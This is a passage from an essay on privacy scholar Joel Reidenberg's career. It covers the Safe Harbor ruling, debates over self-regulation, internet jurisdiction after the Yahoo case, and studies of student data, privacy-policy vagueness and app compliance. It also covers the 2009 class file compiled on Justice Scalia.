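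The court ruled that the authority had to be free to examine the complaint. It also held that "adequate" protection means protection essentially equivalent to Europe's own. Safe Harbor bound companies but not the American government, and national security and American law took priority over its principles when they conflicted. The Commission had made no finding about limits on government access to the data, or about remedies for Europeans whose data the government obtained.

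The case centred on government surveillance, whereas Reidenberg's testimony was about what companies do. The court also said it did not need to examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles, so it never ruled on most of his complaints, which were about whether the principles were too weak, whether the FTC could enforce them and whether victims could get damages.

Reidenberg's criticism was closest to the court's ruling on how the Commission reached its decision. He pointed out in 2001 that the directive required an assessment of a foreign country's rules in force, and that Safe Harbor was not yet operating when the Commission approved it. The court likewise found that the Commission had never established that the United States ensured adequate protection through its law or international commitments. Reidenberg had also criticised Safe Harbor's exception for conflicting American law, but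 he did not apply that criticism to intelligence agencies.

The judgment also bears on an argument between Reidenberg and Aaron at the 2001 hearing. Bart Gordon, a congressman from Tennessee, asked whether European countries could override the FTC. Aaron said no, because the European Commission could overrule a national authority that blocked data to a Safe Harbor company. Reidenberg cited Article 3 of the Commission's decision, which let national authorities suspend transfers in certain circumstances. Asked why he disagreed, Aaron said, "I negotiated it and I know what those words mean." Reidenberg had read the article correctly, but its conditions were strict, which was consistent with Aaron's account of the deal. The court struck down Article 3 because the Commission had no power to restrict independent authorities in this way.

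The European Union and the United States replaced Safe Harbor with the Privacy Shield in 2016. The Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in July 2020, again mainly because of American surveillance. A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in 2023 after President Biden set new limits on surveillance and created a court-like body to hear Europeans' complaints. The European Union's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed to the Court of Justice.

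### Rights without remedies

Reidenberg objected to Safe Harbor partly because it relied on self-regulation, which was also American policy at home. In 1997 the Clinton administration had said that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce. Supporters of self-regulation argued that technology changes faster than legislation and that companies have a commercial reason to earn their customers' trust. Aaron told Congress that the European directive dated from before the World Wide Web and was often rigid or silent on newer technology.

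Jonathan Winer, a lawyer and former State Department official, went further at the same hearing. Citing research by consumer groups, he said that American websites protected privacy better in practice than European ones. In his own statement, Reidenberg cited a survey by Consumers International, probably the same research, which found that European sites did not routinely tell users what they did with their data. He answered that European countries at least had laws and penalties to use against such companies.

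Two years later, Reidenberg (2003) examined the American side of that comparison in *Privacy Wrongs in Search of Remedies*. Public agencies and private individuals could often do little after a company had misused personal data. The FTC could act against a company that broke a promise about privacy, but a company that made no promise was much safer. Individuals had trouble fitting their complaints into older kinds of lawsuit. In the Illinois case he had mentioned to Congress, the court found that cardholders had no claim against American Express, which had sorted them by their spending habits and rented out the lists.

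Supporters of self-regulation answered that people can protect themselves by refusing consent. Aaron said that Americans are free to trade their information for a benefit, and Winer called informed consent central to the American system. Reidenberg disagreed because he regarded privacy as a political right. He told the subcommittee that the law does not let citizens sell their votes, and that if people have to give up privacy to save a few dollars, only the rich will have it. This was the main disagreement between the two sides, and evidence about how well websites behave cannot settle it.

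Reidenberg predicted that the mismatch between wrongs and remedies would be unstable and eventually lead to stronger legal rights. By 2025 about twenty states had passed general privacy laws, starting with California in 2018, but Congress had not. The state laws gave many Americans rights over their data that they did not have in 2003. Most of these laws leave enforcement to public officials, however, so many people still cannot sue a company that ignores those rights.

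### Whose law applies online

In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo, the American internet company, to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its website. French law prohibits displaying such objects for sale, while the American constitution protects such displays. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were. Three experts advised the court that Yahoo could recognise about 70 per cent of French users from their network addresses, and close to 90 per cent if it also asked users their nationality.

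Many American commentators thought the order threatened free speech. Reidenberg defended the order in "Yahoo and Democracy on the Internet" (2002), arguing that an elected government should not have to give up its laws because engineers had designed a network without regard to borders.

Winning a case is of little use if the defendant has no property or staff in the country. In "States and Internet Enforcement" (2003–2004), Reidenberg suggested that states could act through the network itself, by ordering internet providers or payment companies to cut off an offender. He also discussed more aggressive tools, such as filters, devices that intercept traffic, and worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. In "Technology and Internet Jurisdiction" (2005), he compared companies that claimed to be beyond the reach of national courts with hackers who flood a website until it stops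 working. He argued that the companies' own technology undermined this claim, since a company that can collect so much information about its users can also find out where they are.

Two American lawyers, David Johnson and David Post, had taken the opposing view in 1996, arguing that online activity has no natural location and should develop its own law. They worried that a website visible everywhere would have to obey every country's laws at once. Filtering by location addresses much of this worry, because Yahoo could block an auction in France and leave it open in Ohio. But filtering costs money, and some users will always get around it.

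These papers partly fit "Lex Informatica", where Reidenberg valued technical rules because they could vary by place and enforce themselves. Filtering by location does both. But he had also preferred indirect influence there, and readers set their own limits in a PICS filter. In the Yahoo case, a court set the limit and users had no say. By 2004 he was willing to have the state attack an offender's computers. He had kept his theory of how technology regulates people but given up much of his preference for indirect influence.

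He justified such enforcement as a duty of democratic states. But filters work just as well for unelected governments, so limits on their use have to come from law and politics.

### Other public roles

Reidenberg's advisory work began with the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied scientific questions for Congress until Congress closed it in 1995. He sat on several of its advisory panels, whose outside experts guided and reviewed its studies. He told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he had advised the office during the 103rd and 104th Congresses, so between 1993 and 1995. In 1997 he was an expert consultant to the FTC, whose authority over Safe Harbor he later questioned.

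In 2001, Reidenberg called the federal credit reporting law very important but complained of its "tortured" definitions. He testified to Congress on financial privacy in 2003, when it was deciding whether to keep barring states from passing stricter rules on some parts of credit reporting. Congress made the bar permanent that December. In May 2004, the French data protection authority heard his views on "positive" credit registers, which record all of a person's loans. France's national register listed only people who had fallen behind on their payments, whereas American credit bureaus had long kept fuller records.

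He was then a special assistant attorney general for the State of Washington in 2005–2006, a post connected with privacy litigation, according to Fordham University. He also contributed to a 2008 study for the European Commission that compared privacy policies in electronic communications. By 2018 he had worked as an expert on intellectual property for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency.

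In 2014 Reidenberg joined the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential statements of what the law is or should be. He became an adviser to its *Principles of the Law, Data Privacy*, a set of recommendations for lawmakers and courts. Schwartz and another professor wrote the drafts, and the advisers commented on them. The institute approved the principles in 2019.

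By December 2017 Reidenberg was also one of 16 arbitrators for the Privacy Shield, according to Privacy Laws & Business. Europeans could take a complaint against a member company to arbitration if other procedures had failed. The arbitrators could order the company to correct or delete a person's data, for example, but could not award damages, which he had criticised Safe Harbor for lacking. The Data Privacy Framework kept a roster of arbitrators, which includes a retired federal judge, according to the ICDR-AAA's *Hon. Shira Scheindlin*.

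## Studies of what companies and schools do with personal data

In testimony to a House committee, Reidenberg traced his research on schools to a speech he heard in October 2006, when he was an elected member of the school board in Millburn, New Jersey (Reidenberg 2010, *Statement of Joel R. Reidenberg*). In the speech, the state's education commissioner praised NJ SMART, a new state database of schoolchildren. The district would have to send the state detailed records on each pupil, but the board had never heard of the programme. Reidenberg thought that taking part would breach the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which limits what federally funded schools can disclose about pupils without their parents' consent.

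### State databases

CLIP's researchers reviewed publicly available information from all 50 states and reported in October 2009 that most states had databases in which individual children could be identified. About a third collected social security numbers, 22 per cent recorded pregnancies, and 72 per cent recorded signs of family wealth. Louisiana's schools had to report the social security number of every child disciplined for foul language. Florida recorded the birth weight of a teenage mother's baby.

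Protections were much rarer. Only 18 states had detailed rules on who could use the data and for what, and only ten had a policy on when to delete it. Without such a policy, an education department might keep its own copy of a teenager's criminal record indefinitely, even after a court sealed it.

These counts are based on what the states had published. Some states may have had internal rules the researchers could not see, so the number with protections is a minimum. In Alabama, Arizona, Maryland, Nevada and Oklahoma, the public could not find out key facts about the databases, including what data they held. Reidenberg treated this secrecy as one of the study's main findings.

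He told the committee that he did not oppose using data to judge schools. He thought states could often do so with figures for groups of pupils, without individual records. But officials who want to know whether particular children are improving have to link each child's results from year to year. The study proposed handling this with a "firewall", which very few states had. The state would follow a coded record, and only the local school would know which pupil it belonged to.

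The federal government was paying for many of these systems. According to NAICU's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for private colleges, federal support had reached about $500 million by late 2009. Reidenberg asked Congress to attach three conditions to this funding. States would have to justify each item of identifiable data in a law or regulation, set time limits for keeping it, and create an oversight mechanism, such as a chief privacy officer in the education department.

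Congress did not impose these measures. In 2011 the Department of Education proposed to relax the rules on sharing records from state databases. According to Fordham CLIP's *Children's Educational Records and Privacy*, CLIP used the 2009 findings to argue that many of the changes contradicted FERPA. The department adopted most of the changes that December. Some states later created privacy officers, including New York in 2014.

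### School contracts with cloud companies

School districts were also giving pupils' data to private companies that ran their email, lunch payments, bus routes and homework sites. FERPA allows this without parents' consent if, among other conditions, the district keeps direct control of the records, so its contract with the company is very important.

For *Privacy and Cloud Computing in Public Schools* (2013), Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues chose 54 school districts across the country, with equal numbers of large, medium and small ones. They used state open-records laws to request every relevant contract, staff policy and notice to parents. Only 23 districts answered in time. Four said they used no outside services, but the websites of three of them suggested otherwise, so the researchers excluded those three and analysed the other 20.

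The study's most quoted figure, that 95 per cent of districts used cloud services, represents 19 of 20 districts. A quarter of the districts told parents about the services. Fewer than 7 per cent of the contracts restricted companies from selling student information or using it for marketing, and many let the company change the terms without notice. Eleven districts had at least one contract from which the researchers could not tell what the service was for.

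The final sample was weaker than planned. It included only three of the 18 small districts and none of the four largest districts, New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Miami. The researchers recorded "no" both when a contract lacked a protection and when the documents were too incomplete to tell, which may overstate how many protections were missing. A contract that does not forbid a company to sell data is also not evidence that the company sold any. The researchers said they were not auditing any district or company.

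Microsoft paid for the work through a gift to CLIP, and Reidenberg held Princeton's Microsoft professorship when the study came out. Microsoft was competing with Google to supply schools, and the study's recommendation that districts take a public position on advertising-funded services was more awkward for Google than for Microsoft. But the contracts were public records, and CLIP offered to show them to anyone who wanted to check the results.

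Keith Krueger, who led an association of school technology officials, said the research should be a "wakeup call" for educators, policymakers and companies (Tech & Learning's *Response to Fordham Study on K-12 Privacy and Cloud Computing*). But the companies' trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, told a House hearing in June 2014 that existing law and business practice already protected students. That October it helped launch a pledge not to sell student information or use it to target advertising. As with Safe Harbor, joining was voluntary, but the FTC could enforce the pledge against companies that signed.

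Reidenberg testified at the same hearing and at another in February 2015. He asked Congress to extend FERPA to student information held by companies, ban uses unrelated to education, and require written contracts limiting companies' use of the data. He also wanted penalties that officials might actually use. FERPA's main sanction is to cut off a school's federal funding, which the Department of Education had never done, and parents cannot sue under the act. Members of both parties introduced student privacy bills in 2015, but none became law. In 2014, California had already barred online school services from selling pupils' data or using it for targeted advertising.

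### Lists of students for sale

Neither FERPA nor the California law covered data brokers, companies that collect personal information from many sources and sell it. Russell, Reidenberg and colleagues spent several years trying to find out what a determined parent could learn about these brokers. In *Transparency and the Marketplace for Student Data* (2018), they identified only 14 that definitely sold or advertised student information, or had previously done so. Buyers could choose students by ethnicity, religion, family wealth or even "awkwardness".

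The researchers asked one broker for a list of girls aged 14 and 15 to whom they could market family planning services. A sales representative left a message saying he could supply it. Eighteen months later, another representative told them that the company's email addresses belonged to parents, not students. The company was willing to sell a list, but the researchers did not buy it and so did not learn what it would have contained.

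Reidenberg and his colleagues had little success tracing where data brokers got their information about students. One source was surveys that students fill in about college and careers. Six big-city school districts and New York State's education department answered records requests, and nothing in their replies indicated that they supplied data to brokers.

Ten high school students also collected the advertising they received by post and email over 10 to 14 days. Of 232 items, 212 were about colleges, student funding or the military. The other 20 included a credit card offer and a toenail fungus treatment. The researchers acknowledged that ten students are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result does not suggest that students receive much unrelated advertising. The researchers' case rests more on secrecy, because families could not find out who held the data, correct it or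 stop its sale. They recommended giving students rights like those Americans have over their credit reports.

Vermont passed the country's first data broker law in 2018. Russell and colleagues wrote in the study that the state had held hearings in response to many of the issues they had identified, and that testimony based on their early findings inspired a provision on minors. The paper was among the materials submitted to Vermont's lawmakers. The provision also fits the claim well, since it requires a broker that knows it holds minors' data to describe separately how it collects and sells that data.

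Reidenberg's team can reasonably claim a part in one section of the law, but the case that it influenced the law as a whole is weaker. The FTC had called for a federal law on data brokers in 2014, and the theft of records on more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 gave legislators a much more prominent reason to act. The law was enacted on 22 May 2018, two weeks before CLIP released the finished study.

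### How people read privacy policies

American companies mostly rely on "notice and choice," meaning that they publish a privacy policy and people who dislike it can go elsewhere. Reidenberg had long opposed self-regulation on principle. He could now test whether the notices worked, with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon including Norman Sadeh and Lorrie Cranor.

For *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues gave the same privacy policies from shopping and news websites to privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and ordinary internet users. Each group answered nine basic questions about what the companies collected, shared and kept. The groups agreed about some kinds of collection and deletion, but often disagreed about sharing. The experts also disagreed with one another, so the confusion came partly from the policies' wording and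 would not have been solved by educating readers better.

The paper concludes that such policies may mislead the public and that the law could treat them as unfair and deceptive. The experiment supports the first point better than the second. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's words were likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their decisions. Two readers can disagree about a vague sentence without either being misled in that way. But the participants were asked to read the policies, which most people never do, so the public probably knows even less than the test suggested.

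To measure the vagueness of privacy policies, Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016) sorted vague terms into four types in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*. In the sentence "We may generally share certain information as necessary", "may" is a term of modality, which leaves open whether the company shares anything. "Generally" is a generalization, "certain" is a vague quantity, and "as necessary" is an undefined condition.

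To score the terms, the team showed people pairs of sentences and asked which was vaguer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into weights. The chance that people pick one wording as the vaguer of two equals its weight divided by the sum of both weights:

*P*(A is vaguer than B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80 out of 100 people find "We generally share your address" vaguer than "We share your address as necessary". If the second sentence has a weight of 1, the first must have a weight of 4, because 4 / (4 + 1) is 80 per cent. Comparing many pairs puts all the wordings on one scale, which software can use to find vague terms in a policy and rate the whole document. The team compared its ratings with two benchmarks to test whether disclosures required by government were clearer than those the market produced.

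Bhatia and colleagues found in a companion experiment that vaguer wording made people less willing to share their information (*A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, 2016). That gives honest companies a commercial reason to write clearly. Reidenberg also gave a legal reason in the summary of a talk at Princeton CITP, where he argued that a policy without clear statements contains no enforceable promise.

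A policy with a low score can still offer poor privacy, since a statement such as "We sell your address to anyone who pays" is clear. The project slides *Usable Privacy Policies* (2017) also list harms that even a clear notice cannot prevent, such as poor security and companies breaking their own promises.

### California's privacy regulations

Two months before Reidenberg died, Fordham Law's *The California Consumer Privacy Act* (2020) said that the act "relies heavily" on the work of Reidenberg, Thomas Norton and CLIP, and that 25 per cent of the documents it referred to were Fordham scholarship. His obituary in Fordham Law News called his research a "cornerstone" of the act.

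Both statements confuse the act with the regulations made under it. California's legislature hurriedly passed the act in June 2018 to keep a similar measure off the ballot. The state's attorney general then drafted the regulations and listed the ambiguity paper among the documents he had relied on. The regulations require companies to write privacy notices in plain language and avoid legal jargon, a requirement the paper supports. But the paper had little to do with the act's central rights, such as the right to stop a company selling one's data. Fordham's percentage is based on a count of documents and does not measure how much any of them mattered.

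The new rules did not quickly solve the problem the paper described. For *Fighting the Fog*, a 2021 follow-up, researchers from CLIP and Carnegie Mellon examined 95 privacy policies from popular websites and surveyed 364 Californians. Companies interpreted the act's definitions differently, which affected how well people understood what the companies did. The researchers blamed vague terms in the act as well as companies that may not have complied. In 2026 California's privacy agency was again asking for comments on notices, and Consumer Reports (2026) suggested that the agency first consider who better notices would be for.

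### A million apps

Even a clear privacy policy may be untrue. *MAPS* (Zimmeck, Story et al., 2019), which Reidenberg wrote with seven colleagues, describes a system that compared what phone apps could do with what their policies disclosed. The system searched each app's code for functions that collect data, such as the phone's location, and used machine learning to find statements about the same practices in the app's policy. If the code could collect location data and the policy did not mention it, the system recorded a potential compliance issue.

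In *Natural language processing*, Story, Zimmeck and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,035,853 free Android apps from Google's store. They found that many had no privacy policy and that 12.1 per cent had at least one potential issue involving location. Problems with third parties, such as advertising companies whose code developers include in their apps, were particularly common.

The problems MAPS found were only potential ones, because an app may contain code that it never runs and MAPS sometimes misread policies. Its scores for recognising that a policy did not disclose a practice ranged from 78 to 100 per cent, depending on the practice. At that scale, even a small error rate means thousands of problems are wrongly flagged. MAPS was therefore best suited to helping regulators choose which apps to investigate first, and someone still had to check each case. It was a large advance on the school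 studies in one respect, because it examined what the apps could do as well as the documents.

Language models have since made reading the policies much easier. Reidenberg's project had paid law students to label 115 policies by hand to train software. In 2024 Sadeh and three colleagues reported that ChatGPT could identify data practices with a score above 93 per cent, using only instructions and a few examples. By 2026 anyone could give a policy to a chatbot and ask whether the company shares their location. A model can identify "we may share certain information" as vague, but it cannot determine from the policy what the company actually shares.

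### The file on Justice Scalia

Reidenberg's best-known fact-finding was a class assignment. Each year he had his privacy class compile a file on someone from online sources, and according to Fordham Now, he was usually the subject himself. After Justice Antonin Scalia told a conference in early 2009 that it was silly to think that "every single datum about my life is private", Reidenberg had the class compile a file on Scalia instead.

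The students compiled a 15-page file on Scalia. According to NYU Journalism, it included his home address and the value of his house, the films and food he liked, his wife's personal email address and photographs of his grandchildren. The file stayed on a password-protected site for the class, but Reidenberg described it at a Fordham conference, and the legal blog Above the Law reported his remarks.

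Scalia stood by his remark when the blog asked him about the file. He had meant that the law need not protect every fact about him, and he added that people can act irresponsibly within the law. He called the exercise an example of "perfectly legal, abominably poor judgment" (Turley (2009), in *Scalia Slams Fordham Law Professor For Privacy Invasion*). A writer at the Cato Institute sided with Scalia and called the class a "collective jerk" in the title of his post. The writer also said that Reidenberg had apparently sent Scalia the file, but in the other accounts Scalia was answering the blog.

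In a reply on the TeachPrivacy blog, Reidenberg complained of misinformation about the exercise and explained that the course examined how technology can both invade and protect privacy. He told Above the Law that Scalia's objection showed the value of the assignment. This was a good retort, but the argument was weak. Scalia had said only that the law should not forbid such investigations, not that he would enjoy being investigated, so his annoyance was consistent with his view.

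The file is better evidence of what happens when someone collects scattered facts in one place. Each item was available on its own, but from all of them together a stranger could learn where the family lived and what the grandchildren looked like. Johnson (2011) used the file this way in *Campaign Disclosure, Privacy and Transparency*, as a "powerful example" of how the internet had changed public information. She also cited a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court refused to make the FBI release a man's criminal record, partly because a compiled record threatens privacy more than scattered court files do. Scalia joined that opinion, but it concerned what the government must disclose, not what private citizens may collect.

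The Scalia file shows that a class could compile this information about one famous man over a semester. It does not show how much a stranger could find about an ordinary person in an afternoon, and no one used the file to harm him. To learn how common such exposure is, researchers would have had to repeat the search for a sample of people, just as CLIP studied a sample of school districts.

Reidenberg drew much broader conclusions in *The Transparent Citizen* (Reidenberg 2015), an article he developed from a 2010 talk at Harvard on the same subject. He argued that people's online activity erodes the boundary between public and private information. The government can then obtain from companies what it would otherwise need legal authority to collect, and so avoid the usual checks on its power. People who want to escape observation turn to anonymity tools, which also help criminals evade the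 law. As in his work on Safe Harbor, he expected that only treaties would end the resulting conflicts between countries.

The Scalia file supports the first of these steps. It has little bearing on government power, since students compiled it. Reidenberg's better evidence on that point was the surveillance Snowden had revealed. The Supreme Court accepted part of the concern in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past location records from a phone company. The ruling was narrow, and American agencies have continued to buy location data from brokers without a warrant.
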